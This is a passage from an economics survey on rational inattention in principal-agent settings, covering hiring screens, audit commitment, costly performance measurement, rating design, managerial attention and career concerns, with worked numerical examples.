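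Much of the damage comes from the employer being free to choose how closely to look. The fixed test described earlier is right 88% of the time, so an unqualified person has a 0.12 chance of passing whether the pool is 50% or 85% good, and applying is not worth 3. Unqualified people start to apply only when the pool is so good that the employer hires even those who fail the test, and the pool settles at 88% good instead of 70%.

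A larger loss from a bad hire can even help the employer. Acharya and Wee (2020) argued in *Rational Inattention in Hiring Decisions* that unsuitable workers cost firms more in recessions, so inattentive firms become choosier and reject more applicants to be safe. In the entry example, if a bad hire costs 2 instead of 1, the pool settles at 95% good, with fewer than four unqualified applicants, and the employer's net payoff rises from 46 to 63. Most unqualified people stay away because they know this employer has a reason to read the files.

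More screening does not always improve an applicant pool, however, because candidates decide whether and where to apply partly based on their chances. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025) analyses two firms whose candidates can apply to only one of them, so each firm's selection procedure affects who applies. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) showed that adding an early screening stage can lower the average quality of applicants, because only people who pass that stage then face the more burdensome parts of applying, such as preparing for a test and travelling to it.

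Suppose in Koren's model that a suited candidate always passes the main test, an unsuited one passes 20% of the time, the job is worth 1 to either, and taking the test costs 0.5. Candidates have only an impression of whether they are suited. Without a gatekeeper, a candidate should apply if they think their chance of being suited is at least 37.5%. With a gatekeeper who judges suitability correctly 75% of the time, a candidate who thinks the chance is only 17% can apply. If the gatekeeper approves them, their chance of being suited rises to 37.5% and they can take the test. If not, they can skip the test at no cost. Whether a preliminary check deters or encourages weak candidates depends on whether they bear the cost before or after it.

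### Promising to look

The employer in the entry example would do much better with a binding promise to examine every file closely enough to catch more than 70% of unqualified applicants. If everyone knew of this promise, no unqualified person would apply. Without it, an employer who expected only qualified applicants would have no reason to read their files. Unqualified people can foresee this, so some of them apply.

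Economists first worked out this problem for audits. In *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, Khalil (1991) studied a principal who decides after production whether to audit an agent's costs. The principal's decision is therefore a best reply to how often the agent lies.

Suppose a repairer gains 10 by faking a log and loses 30 if the employer catches them. A fake costs the employer 20, and checking a log costs 2 and recovers the whole loss. The repairer has no reason to fake if the employer checks more than a quarter of the logs, since 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30. An employer who could commit to checking just over a quarter would see no fakes and spend about 0.5 per log. Without commitment, the employer checks only if at least one log in ten is fake, because 0.1 × 20 = 2. In equilibrium, one log in ten is fake and the employer checks a quarter of all logs. Faking and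 checking together then cost the employer 2 per log, four times as much as with commitment.

In this simple game, the employer checks about as often with commitment as without it. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, let the principal choose the contract as well, and found that audits are then more likely when the principal can't commit. The contract has to give the principal a reason to audit as well as the agent a reason to comply, so the principal accepts some cheating, without which there would be no reason to audit. An agent with high production costs is asked to produce more than would be efficient if the principal knew the costs. This probably helps to explain the extra audits, since a larger order makes it more profitable to claim high costs falsely.

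A principal who cannot commit to an audit policy alone may be able to do so through a third party. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government auditing income tax can do as well as with full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on public totals. In *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015), the agent reports to a mediator, who then recommends to the principal whether to audit.

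These solutions suit audits better than attention. An outsider can confirm that an audit took place, but it is much harder to tell whether a manager read forty applications closely or skimmed them. Commitments not to look are easier to keep, as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior shows, and can benefit the person who makes them. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2023) found that in one kind of repeated bargaining, a person does better if they see the other side's offers less clearly. His example is a firm whose skilled lawyers make its offers clear and whose busy chief executive cannot attend closely to the replies.

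### When checking seems to cost nothing

The standard cost of attention causes trouble where commitment matters most. The cost depends on how much uncertainty a person removes, and someone who is certain has none to remove. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the employer wants to know for sure whether a repair log is genuine. For logs of the same length, this costs 0.16 per log if one in ten is fake, 0.028 if one in a hundred is, 0.004 if one in a thousand is, and nothing if the employer is already sure that none are.

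The entry example therefore has a second equilibrium, in which everyone expects only good people to apply. The employer can then examine every file perfectly without using any attention and would reject any bad applicant, so bad people don't apply. The employer gets the full benefit of promising to examine the files without having made that promise.

Doron Ravid analysed this problem in a bargaining game where a seller makes an offer and the buyer has to pay attention to find out what it is, as with a long contract full of extra clauses. In *Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid 2018), the seller makes repeated offers, and the buyer can deter some of them by threatening to look for them. The threat requires no attention because events with zero probability do not enter the entropy formula. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid 2020), the seller makes a single offer,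 and the same problem leads to many equilibria. When both sides know what the good is worth to the buyer, any division of the gains is possible. If the buyer is sure that the price will be 3, they can confirm it without using any attention and refuse anything else, so the seller asks for 3, and the same reasoning applies to a price of 7.

Ravid accepts only equilibria in which the buyer's strategy would still make sense if there were a tiny chance of an unexpected offer. This removes the free threats and also the second equilibrium in the entry example. An employer who thought that one applicant in a thousand was bad would hire everyone without checking, because perfect checking would cost 0.004 per applicant and save only 0.001. Unqualified people would then apply until the pool was 70% good.

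Even so, trade sometimes fails in Ravid's game. Suppose both sides know that the good is worth 10 to the buyer, and the price of attention is 2. The seller asks for 10, as they would if the buyer saw every offer perfectly, but the buyer now accepts only 80% of the time. If the buyer always accepted, they would have no reason to look, and the seller would ask for more than 10. Wolitzky reached a similar conclusion for a buyer who sees offers with a fixed kind of noise, so the result does not depend on the entropy cost. *Competing to Commit*, by Cusumano et al., later extended Ravid's condition to markets with several firms.

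Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, argued that the problem lies in the cost function. In older statistical theory, the cost of information depends on the procedure used to get it, such as reading a contract or hiring a consultant, and not on what a person believed beforehand. They proved that no such cost can shrink to zero as a person becomes certain, unless it is zero for everyone. The entropy cost does shrink to zero, so it cannot be the cost of carrying out a procedure. They require only that every informative procedure costs something. In the bargaining game, this guarantees that trade sometimes fails, without any extra condition on equilibria.

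They also show how to repair the entropy cost by calculating what each procedure would cost someone with a fixed reference belief, such as even odds, and applying that cost to everyone. A way of reading files that is right 88% of the time would then cost 0.16 per file in any pool. With this cost, the entry example settles at a pool that is 66% good instead of 70%, and the equilibrium with free checking no longer exists, because an employer who expects only good applicants will not incur a cost to examine them.

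Ravid defends the original formula by arguing that familiar things are easier to take in, so a routine contract needs less attention than an unusual one. That seems right for understanding a document, but much less so for catching someone who has changed one clause. When a principal is trying to detect misbehaviour, the version of Denti and colleagues is more believable. Once the free threats are gone, both versions predict that some misbehaviour persists.

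### When the agent is the inattentive one

Many papers that combine rational inattention with principals and agents are about the opposite problem, in which the principal wants to make sure that the agent pays attention. The agent's attention is then a hidden action.

*Delegation of Investment Decisions, and Optimal Remuneration of Agents* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 2017) studies an investor who hires a fund manager or chief executive to decide whether to back a project. The investor cannot see how carefully the agent investigates, so the contract can depend only on whether the agent invests and, if so, on the return. Suppose the agent cares only about money, λ is 0.5, and the agent gets 2 after a good investment and nothing after a bad one, with both equally likely beforehand. If the pay for not investing is above 1.66, the agent turns the project down without studying it, and if it is below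 0.34, the agent invests without studying it. The agent studies the project only if the pay is between these two values. The investor therefore has to pay the agent for turning projects down and make bad investments cost the agent something. In the best contracts that Lindbeck and Weibull find, the bonus rises with the return, but at a decreasing rate.

Other papers vary what the principal controls. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), a firm hires a consultant to predict a product's long-term profits. Nobody will know those profits for years, so the firm has to base the consultant's pay on noisy early evidence such as first sales. In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the principal decides what information to provide and the agent decides how much of it to take in.

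An inattentive agent makes worse decisions, and the principal responds by adjusting the agent's pay or simplifying the information. When the principal is inattentive, agents' incentives change, and they may show more initiative, fake a log or apply for a job they can't do. Aghion and Tirole's model includes both kinds of inattention, since the superior and the subordinate each decide how much to learn, and each learns less when they expect the other to learn more.

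## Paying for performance when measuring it costs attention

An employer who pays for results has to measure them. In Holmstrom's example, a machine repairer earns more the longer the machine runs, so the employer must know the running time. When measuring takes attention, the employer can get the same effort either by measuring carefully and paying a modest bonus or by measuring roughly and paying a larger one. This choice is easiest to study when all workers are equally able, so effort is the only thing about them the employer does not know.

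In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) credited James Mirrlees with the first general study of how to motivate someone whose effort is hidden. Mirrlees (1976), in *The Optimal Structure of Incentives and Authority Within an Organization*, described two kinds of firm. In the first, the employer sees each person's performance perfectly but not their ability, and Mirrlees gave strong reasons to expect wages to match what each worker adds, unless the employer faces little competition for workers. In the second, the employer sees performance imperfectly and must pay to assess output accurately, so it has to choose how much accuracy to buy. Mu and colleagues note that Mirrlees's conclusions about the second case were mostly qualitative, because the mathematics quickly becomes difficult.

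### What accuracy is worth

Suppose a worker's output is high with probability 0.8 if they work and 0.4 if they do not, and working costs them 1. The employer receives a report of output that is correct with probability $q$, and pays a bonus when the report is "high". Pay cannot be negative, and the worker is risk-neutral.

A worker who works gets a "high" report with probability $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$. One who does not work gets it with probability $0.4q + 0.6(1-q)$. The difference is $0.4(2q-1)$, and the bonus times this difference has to cover the cost of working. The smallest sufficient bonus is therefore

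$$b = \frac{1}{0.4(2q-1)}.$$

The employer's attention is the mutual information between output and the report, given that the worker works.

| Accuracy $q$ | Bonus | Expected pay | Mutual information | Total cost, λ = 1 | Total cost, λ = 2 | Worker's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.13 | 2.31 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.75 | 5.00 | 3.25 | 0.09 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 2.25 |

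With λ = 1, perfect accuracy has the lowest total cost of the three. With λ = 2, the lowest total cost comes from accepting one wrong report in ten and paying more. If the employer can choose any accuracy, the best choice is about 0.97 for λ = 1 and 0.92 for λ = 2, with total costs of 2.47 and 2.80. Perfect accuracy is never the best choice, because the last step to certainty takes a lot of attention. Going from 0.97 to 1 would cut expected pay by 0.08 but require another 0.11 of mutual information.

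The worker's surplus, which is expected pay minus the cost of working, rises as the employer attends less. Mu and colleagues' simulated employers, who also pay for attention, likewise leave their workers better off and make less profit. But if attention is expensive enough, the employer stops measuring. Effort raises the chance of high output by 0.4, so if high output is worth 6.5 more than low output, effort is worth 2.6 to the employer. That is more than the total cost of 2.47 when the price of attention, λ, is 1, but less than the 2.80 when λ is 2. So at λ = 2 the employer measures nothing and pays nothing, the worker does not work, and the worker's surplus falls to zero.

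### Which mistakes cost money

The reports in this example are equally likely to be wrong about high and low output, but the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Suppose the employer sometimes overlooks high output but never pays a bonus for low output. However often the employer overlooks high output, a worker who works is then twice as likely to get a bonus as one who does not, so expected pay is also twice as high. The difference must be 1, so expected pay for working is 2.00, the same as with perfect accuracy.

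Spot checks therefore keep the total cost low. If the employer measures output perfectly in one randomly chosen week in ten and pays nothing in other weeks, the bonus has to be 25, but expected pay is still 2.00. Mutual information is 0.05 a week, compared with 0.50 for perfect measurement every week. With λ = 2, the total cost is 2.10, compared with 2.81 for reports that are 90% accurate every week. With one check in a hundred weeks, the bonus is 250 and the total cost is 2.01. The worker's surplus is 1.00 at both rates of checking. In this example, workers gain from an inattentive employer only if inattention leads the employer to reward poor results.

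Rare checks with huge prizes have drawbacks. Most workers dislike risk, and an employer who owes someone 250 for one good week is strongly tempted to dispute it.

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, shows when one way of measuring performance is cheaper for an employer than another. A worker's effort depends only on what they expect to earn after each true outcome. If reports are 90% accurate and pay cannot be negative, expected earnings can be at most nine times as high after high output as after low output. At 75% accuracy, the limit is three times. Perfect measurement has no such limit, and neither do spot checks, since the employer can pay only when a check finds high output. Xia proves that, for workers who do not mind risk and cannot receive negative pay, one measure is at least as cheap as another in every hidden-action problem exactly when it allows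 every pattern of expected earnings that the other allows. By this test, spot checks and perfect measurement are equally good.

The result changes if there is a ceiling on pay. With a maximum bonus of 10, an employer who checks one week in ten can offer the worker only 1 in expected earnings for high output, which is too little to make them work. An employer who checks every week can easily offer 2.5. Xia shows that the comparison with a ceiling also gives the right ranking for workers who dislike risk, whatever the exact shape of their preferences. This ranks more pairs of measures than Holmstrom's (1979) result on extra signals, which can compare two measures only if one contains all the information in the other. Xia's rankings are based only on pay, so an employer who also counts attention may do best with a lower-ranked measure, as in the choice between 90% and perfect accuracy at λ =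 2.

### Dividing attention between two tasks

Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer with limited attention has to divide it among them. Gil and Mondria (2008), in *Managerial Attention Allocation in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described their model as the first to apply rational inattention to incentive contracts. The employer in the model has a fixed amount of attention, as in Sims's 2003 model, and sees a noisy report of the worker's effort on each of two tasks. More attention to a task makes its report more precise. The worker dislikes risk, and the contract pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured effort.

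Suppose a unit of effort on either of two tasks is worth 1 to the employer, an amount of effort $e$ on one task costs the worker $e^2/2$, the worker's risk aversion is 1, and the employer has 1 unit of attention. The variance of the report on each task is 1 divided by the attention it gets. The best bonus rate, which also equals the effort, is 1/(1 + variance), and the joint gain to the employer and worker from each task is half its bonus rate. If the employer splits attention equally, each task has a variance of 2 and a bonus rate of one third, so the total joint gain is 0.33. Putting all the attention on one task raises its bonus rate to one half, but the total gain falls to 0.25 because the employer can no longer pay for performance on the other task.

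The answer reverses if attention has increasing returns. A manager who half understands a task may judge it much less than half as well as one who fully understands it. Suppose precision grows with the square of attention, so that half a unit of attention gives a variance of 4. Splitting attention then yields bonus rates of one fifth and a joint gain of 0.20, while concentrating it still yields 0.25. The employer should watch one task closely, pay a high bonus rate for it, and offer no bonus for the other, even though the tasks are identical.

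In Gil and Mondria's model, attention and incentives reinforce each other. A more precise report makes it cheaper to pay for effort, and stronger pay makes precision more valuable. The employer therefore gives more attention and a larger bonus to a task that earns more or is easier to monitor. If each task is useless without the other, so that output is the product of the two efforts, equal attention is best again. The result that one task gets no bonus at all depends on the strong assumption that an employer who ignores a task learns nothing about it. With even a little free information about the neglected task, the employer would offer a small bonus for it.

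Gil and Mondria knew of no direct evidence for the link between attention and incentives within a job. The nearest case they cite comes from trucking, where on-board computers made drivers easier to monitor and firms moved from their own fleets towards outside drivers on contracts with strong incentives. That fits the model, but the trucking researchers did not measure how much attention managers gave to each part of the job.

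### Sorting performance into ratings

In Gil and Mondria's model, the employer chooses how precisely to measure performance, but the measurement is always a number with noise around it. Li and Yang (2020), in *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, let the employer choose the form of the measurement too. Their main example is a call centre, where recordings contain a lot of evidence about how well workers treat customers. Software can turn each recording into a rating such as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". The employer decides how many ratings to have, which calls fall under each, and how much to pay for each.

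In the basic model, a risk-averse worker chooses between high and low effort, and wages cannot be negative. The employer commits to a set of ratings and wages, then bears a cost of λ times the amount of information the rating carries. (Li and Yang write μ for λ.) A call with given features always gets the same rating, so the rating's entropy equals its mutual information with the call. If entropy measures the information, the cost is therefore the same as in rational inattention. Li and Yang's results also hold for many other cost functions, since they require only that the cost depends on how often each rating occurs and rises when the employer splits one rating into two.

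The solution rests on a score for each piece of data:

$$z = 1 - \frac{\text{probability of the data if the worker shirks}}{\text{probability of the data if the worker works}}.$$

A call that is half as likely from a shirker as from someone working has a score of 0.5, and one that is twice as likely has a score of −1. If the worker works, the average score is zero. The worker's gain from working instead of shirking is the average, over all calls, of the score times the satisfaction from the wage. Wages therefore motivate only to the extent that higher scores bring higher wages, and a call's score is the only thing about it that matters for incentives.

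No two ratings should therefore have the same average score. If two did, the employer could merge them, saving attention without changing the worker's incentives. Two ratings should also never lead to the same pay, since the employer would be using attention to tell them apart for no purpose.

Li and Yang prove that each rating should cover an unbroken range of scores, with higher wages for higher ranges. Suppose instead that some calls scoring 0.1 were rated "excellent" and an equal number scoring 0.3 were rated "good". If the employer swapped their ratings, each rating would occur as often as before, so the cost of attention would not change, but the higher wage would go to calls that are stronger evidence of effort. The worker would have more reason to work, and the employer could cut wages slightly. The employer can gain from such swaps until every "excellent" call scores higher than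 every "good" one.

The lowest rating pays zero and is the only one with a negative average score. An employer who cannot pay less than zero has no reason to distinguish bad calls from terrible ones.

In Li and Yang's example, the worker's satisfaction from a wage is its square root, and scores are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If the cost depends only on the number of ratings, $N$, the best cut-offs are at $(2n-1)/(4N-2)$ for $n$ from 1 to $N-1$. With two ratings, the cut-off is 1/6, so the top third of calls earns the bonus. If effort costs the worker 1, the bonus has to be 81, and the average wage is 27. With three ratings, 60% of calls earn nothing, 20% earn 25 and 20% earn 100, and the average wage is 25. A fourth rating lowers the average wage to 24.5, and no number of ratings can lower it below 24. So a third rating is worth having if it costs less than 2, and a fourth if it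 costs less than 0.5.

This helps to explain why employers who hold a great deal of data on each worker still reduce it to a few grades. Li and Yang prove that, in general, a lower cost of attention leads to more informative ratings and a lower average wage, as in the bonus example. They cite surveys by Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen in which manufacturers with better information technology had finer grades for their staff, other things being equal. The surveys' scale runs from pay based on seniority to a red, amber, green or blue light for every employee.

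The same reasoning applies to several workers. When two people do unrelated work, classical theory recommends judging each one separately, because one worker's results carry no information about the other's effort. But even the simplest separate ratings, pass or fail for each worker, produce four combinations. An employer who has only enough attention to distinguish two cases has to give a joint rating, and Li and Yang show that the best one divides the possible pairs of scores along a straight line. The line can separate pairs with a high combined score from the rest, so that the workers are rewarded as a team, or it can separate pairs in which one worker is ahead from pairs in which the other is, which makes a tournament.

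In the example with evenly spread scores, rating two workers separately costs 54 in wages, while paying both whenever their scores add up to more than 0.25 costs about 114. The team scheme is better only if the two extra categories would cost the employer more than 60, so group pay makes sense for unrelated jobs only when the cost of attention is high. Bloom and Van Reenen found that group evaluation was most common where firms had poor access to information technology. This is only a correlation, and Li and Yang say that further work should identify the role of the technology.

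When a worker has several tasks, the employer should put more effort into assessing the ones the worker is more tempted to neglect. A shop might have precise scanner data on how quickly a cashier works but only rough impressions of how friendly they are. The weight of each in the final rating should depend on where the cashier would slack off under the contract, as well as on which is easier to measure.

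Li and Yang's main model does not allow ratings that depend partly on chance, which rules out spot checks, although they relax this in an appendix. They impose the restriction because workers who found out that luck affected their ratings might appeal, sue or leave. That is reasonable for annual grades, but employers and tax authorities do use random inspections, which save a lot of attention in the bonus example.

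### Watching until the answer is clear

Li and Yang's employer already has the data and pays to process it. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, study an employer who must collect it. The worker chooses an effort level once. The employer then watches a running total that grows at a rate equal to that effort, with random ups and downs, and pays a fixed amount per unit of time to watch. They can stop at any moment, and the contract sets in advance when they will stop and what they will then pay the worker.

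The wage depends on how far the total is ahead of or behind the level that the required effort would have produced by that time. Georgiadis and Szentes show that, for a sufficiently risk-averse worker, the employer should stop measuring as soon as the total gets a certain distance ahead or a certain distance behind. The worker receives the base wage, plus a bonus if the total is ahead when measuring stops.

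Suppose the employer stops watching when the worker is 3 ahead or 1 behind. A worker who makes the required effort is neither ahead nor behind on average, so they reach 3 ahead first, and get the bonus, a quarter of the time. The employer watches for 3 units of time on average. If both distances double, to 6 and 2, the worker still gets the bonus a quarter of the time. The bonus has to provide only half as much satisfaction, but the employer watches four times as long, for 12 units on average. As in the bonus example, the employer has to choose between more attention and a larger bonus.

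The employer pays a single bonus because they can stop watching at any time. If they had to watch for a fixed period, they would see a range of results and pay a different wage for each. Instead, they keep watching until the result is clearly good or clearly bad, so they only ever stop at one of two points. This holds however easy watching is, whereas Li and Yang's employer uses more and more ratings as paying attention gets easier. Each prediction has some support. Georgiadis and Szentes point to single bonuses in consulting and banking, and to the many jobs where pay hardly varies but poor performers lose their jobs. I expect their model to fit an employer who has to observe the work in person, and Li and Yang's to fit one with a large store of records.

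In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, no contract is best if the worker minds risk only a little. The employer can always do better by offering a larger bonus with a smaller chance of getting it, and the cost approaches what it would be if effort were visible. The spot checks described earlier work in a similar way. If the worker's coefficient of relative risk aversion is the same at all levels of wealth, the cutoff is one half.

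As with the machine repairer, all these employers can work out the worker's effort from the contract, so they measure performance only because they committed to doing so.

### When the worker cannot see the attention

Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, study a manager who cannot make such a promise and whose attention the worker cannot see. In their example, a chief operating officer regularly meets the head of a division. Attending the meetings takes the officer little effort, but learning enough about the division's problems to recognise a good decision takes much more. That understanding lasts until the division changes or other matters take up the officer's attention. The head of the division can't tell directly whether the officer still understands.

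In the model, a manager is either attentive or not. Attention lapses at random times, and the manager can restore it at once, at a cost. An attentive manager recognises good work more often when the worker makes more effort. An inattentive manager never does, and cannot fake it, because recognising good work means describing what was good about it. The worker values recognition, either for its own sake or because a bonus comes with it. The manager values the worker's output but gets no direct benefit from being attentive.

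Halac and Prat give a numerical example. If the unit of time is a year, attention lasts a year on average and costs 0.09 to restore. Recognition is worth 0.7 to the worker, whose effort ranges from 0 to 1, and an attentive manager recognises good work at a yearly rate equal to that effort. The worker's optimal effort is 0.7 times the probability that the manager is attentive. If the worker could see whether the manager was attentive, the manager would restore attention every time it lapsed, and effort would always be 0.7.

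This cannot be an equilibrium when the worker can't see the manager's attention. A worker who was sure that the manager always restored attention would make an effort of 0.7 whether or not the manager did so, and the manager could then save the 0.09 without losing anything. The worker knows this, so they can't be sure that the manager will restore attention.

Each act of recognition starts a cycle. It proves that the manager is attentive, so the worker becomes certain of this and raises effort to 0.7. The manager then has nothing to gain from further recognition and does not invest.

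As time passes without recognition, the worker has two reasons to doubt that the manager is paying attention. The manager's attention may have lapsed, and an attentive manager would probably have noticed something by now. If the manager has not restored any lost attention after six months, the chance of a lapse alone would reduce the worker's belief to 0.61. The lack of recognition reduces it further, to 0.57, and effort falls to 0.40.

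The fall in effort gives the manager a reason to invest, because another act of recognition would bring effort back to 0.7. Keeping up attention costs about 0.091 a year, including a small amount of interest and the chance that it lapses again. This is worth it if the yearly chance of recognition times the manager's gain from recognition is at least 0.091. At an effort of 0.4, the gain must be at least 0.23. Once the gain is large enough, the manager invests only some of the time, because if investment were certain, the worker would stop worrying and the manager would again have no reason to invest.

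Effort keeps falling even after the manager starts to invest. At an effort of 0.2, the manager is half as likely to have good work to recognise as at 0.4, so recognition must be worth twice as much, 0.45, for investing to be worthwhile. Its value rises only if going without it becomes worse, so the worker's effort must be set to fall further. The prospect of continued decline therefore keeps the manager investing. Halac and Prat also rule out a path on which effort levels off as soon as the manager begins to invest. On such a path, investing would have been even more worthwhile just beforehand, so the manager would have started earlier.

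Eventually the manager's investment declines too, because the equilibrium requires the worker's belief to keep falling, and once the worker is very pessimistic even a modest investment would raise it. Recognition therefore becomes less likely the longer the worker goes without it. For a very patient manager whose cost of restoring attention is close to the highest at which they would invest at all, effort and the chance of recovery both fall towards zero. Two managers with the same costs and equally good workers can therefore have very different teams, depending on when each last happened to notice something good.

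### Why catching bad work is different

Suppose instead that an attentive manager notices faults, and that the worker is penalized when this happens. Halac and Prat suggest that this describes maintenance and quality control, where the visible event is a failure. In jobs based on innovation, it is more often a breakthrough.

Catching a fault also proves to the worker that the manager is attentive, so effort jumps and then declines as before. But here less effort means more faults to catch. If the manager catches faults instead of recognising good work and the other numbers stay the same, a fall in effort from 0.4 to 0.2 raises an attentive manager's yearly rate of catching faults from 0.6 to 0.8. Investing in attention becomes more worthwhile as the worker slackens, so the manager has reason to invest even without the threat of further decline.

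In equilibrium, effort falls until the manager starts investing and then stays constant. If it kept falling, the manager would be more likely to catch a fault and would gain more from catching one. The manager would then certainly invest, and the worker's belief would recover. If effort rose, investing would stop being worthwhile. The manager therefore invests at a constant rate that just offsets the worker's growing doubts. The same holds if good and bad work are equally easy to notice, because effort then does not affect the chance of noticing something.

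An employer who can commit to a monitoring plan may also do best to look for bad work. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) considers an employer who cannot vary pay and can only punish by ending the relationship, such as a medical board overseeing a physician. If the board never wants the physician to shirk, it does best to check for bad news at random times and dismiss the physician if it finds any. The longer the physician goes without bad news, the less often the board checks, and the more informative each check is.

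Halac and Prat derive the decline under simplifying assumptions, including that the worker does not think ahead. A real worker might work a little harder to find out whether the manager is still paying attention. When Halac and Prat computed an equilibrium with a forward-looking worker, effort and investment were both higher, but effort declined in the same way. In other equilibria, the worker expects the manager to invest only at fixed intervals, so confidence jumps on those dates. Halac and Prat found that the manager prefers the gradual decline to the simplest equilibria of that kind.

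Bonuses are only a partial remedy. If managers have to pay a fixed bonus each time they recognize good work, they invest less in attention, because noticing good work now costs them money. Raising the bonus over time might slow the decline, but could not keep effort at its best level. The bonus would have to rise without limit as the worker's doubts grew, and an attentive manager would at some point refuse to go higher because they might actually have to pay it. An inattentive manager could promise any amount, because they would never notice anything to reward.

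## How agents shape what the principal infers

In the models of the previous section, every worker has the same ability, so the employer learns nothing lasting about a worker from the results. When ability varies, the employer also uses this year's results to judge the worker's ability, which affects next year's pay. This gives workers a reason to influence the evidence even if no contract rewards them for it.

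### Signalling, signal-jamming and deception

In Spence's model, job applicants know how able they are and signal it by getting an education that the employer can see. This gives the employer a more accurate belief about their ability, but it can use up much of the gains. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik found that the share used up in one class of cases is simply B/(B+S), where B is the percentage rise in the reward when perceived ability rises by 1%, and S is the percentage fall in the cost of a given signal when true ability rises by 1%. If pay is proportional to perceived ability, and a person who is twice as able finds any credential half as costly, both numbers are 1 and signalling uses up half of the gains.

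Signal-jamming is hidden effort to make one's record look better, such as a repairer working late in the month before an appraisal. A worker can do this without knowing any more about their own ability than the employer does, whereas a signaller must know something about it that the employer does not. The worker only needs to know that the employer will take a better record as a sign of higher ability.

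A lie deceives an employer only if it leaves them with a false belief. If every applicant overstates their experience by a year, and the employer knows this and subtracts a year, nobody is deceived. The applicants still face any drawbacks of lying. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, showed that better outside information makes such lies less attractive. Suppose a worker of ability 1 can make the employer believe it is 2. If the employer will later give a weight of 0.25 to an honest reference, the worker expects the final estimate to be 1.75, so the lie raises it by 0.75 instead of 1.

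Kartik and colleagues also found that fewer people choose to take a test when it is more informative. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, applicants know their own, the test costs 0.25, and the employer pays each applicant their expected ability. If the test measures ability perfectly, only the better half take it. An applicant at 0.5 would net 0.25 by taking it, the same as they would earn by skipping it, since the average ability of those who skip it is 0.25. But if the employer looks only at who took the test and ignores the scores, everyone takes it, because the employer would assume that anyone who skipped it had the lowest ability. Applicants then spend twice as much on tests in total, and the employer learns nothing about their abilities.

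### A career with an inattentive employer

The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers' concern for their reputation would often make explicit incentive contracts unnecessary. Holmstrom (1999) modeled this idea in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982. In the model, neither the worker nor the employers competing to hire them know the worker's ability. Employers pay in advance, so no wage depends directly on the same year's results, but each wage reflects what past results suggest about ability.

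A two-year version shows the role of the employer's attention. In the first year, the worker produces output equal to ability plus effort, $y = \theta + e$. The employer does not see the effort, which costs the worker $e^2/2$. In the second year, the worker has no further career to protect and makes no effort, so the wage is the employer's estimate of their ability. The worker discounts this wage by a factor δ.

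The employer expects some level of effort, $e^*$, and subtracts it from output. Their estimate then moves from the prior mean μ towards the remainder, by the attention weight ξ. Apart from reading errors that average out to zero, the second-year wage is

$$w = \mu + \xi\,(y - e^* - \mu).$$

One more unit of effort raises this wage by ξ, which is worth δξ to the worker in the first year. The worker stops when the cost of a little more effort, which is $e$, reaches that value:

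$$e = \delta\xi.$$

The employer can do the same calculation, so $e^*$ is also δξ. If the employer's loss equals the squared error and the prior variance of ability is 1, the attention weight is 1 − λ/2, or zero if λ is above 2. With δ at 0.9, this gives the following.

| λ | Attention weight ξ | Effort | Cost of effort to the worker | Employer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0 |
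| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The worker's effort does not fool the employer in any of these cases. Suppose average ability is 5 and λ is 1. An average worker produces 5.45, the employer subtracts 0.45, and the estimate is 5 on average, just as it would be if nobody could make any effort. If an average worker made no effort and produced 5, the employer would still subtract 0.45, leaving 4.55, and the estimate of ability would fall from 5 by half the difference, or 0.225. That loss is worth 0.20 to the worker in the first year, twice the 0.10 saved by making no effort. Holmstrom writes that the manager "cannot fool the market" but has to supply the effort that the market expects.

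When the employer attends less to output, the worker has less reason to exert effort. If effort produces something worth 1 per unit, the best level is 1, and inattention moves effort further from that level. The joint gain from effort falls from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.35 at λ = 1 and to zero at λ = 2. If effort only makes the worker's record look better, the best level is 0, and inattention saves the worker the whole cost of effort, but the employer also learns less about which workers are able.

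The textbook version of the model has the same structure but fixes the noise in output in advance. Without discounting, Liang derives an effort equal to the variance of ability divided by the combined variance of ability and noise. With both variances at 1, effort is 0.5, the same as with an inattentive employer at λ = 1. The two versions give different results when the variance of ability changes. If it is 2, effort is 0.67 with fixed noise and 0.75 with the inattentive employer, who looks harder because there is more to find out. If it is 0.5, effort is 0.33 with fixed noise but zero with the inattentive employer, who stops looking.

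### Longer careers

In Holmstrom's model, if ability never changes, effort fades over a career because employers learn more about a worker each year and each new result matters less. If the variances of ability and of the noise in output are both 1, the weight on the latest result is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. Holmstrom cites a study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham suggesting that younger workers were more productive than older workers in the same kind of job, but admits that the evidence was not very strong.

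An inattentive employer who considers each year separately produces a more abrupt decline. At λ = 1, one look reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5, which is the level at which further attention is not worth its cost. The employer then never looks again, and the worker has a reason to impress them only in the first year. (An employer who planned ahead would look more closely at the start, because the information would remain useful.)

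If ability drifts, the employer has to keep looking. Suppose drift adds 0.5 to the variance each year. At λ = 1, the employer then uses an attention weight of 0.5 every year to bring the variance back to 0.5. A good result raises next year's estimate by half its size. In the following year the employer keeps half of the old estimate, so a quarter of the effect remains, and so on. Adding up these effects, effort is

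$$e = \frac{\delta\xi}{1-\delta(1-\xi)},$$

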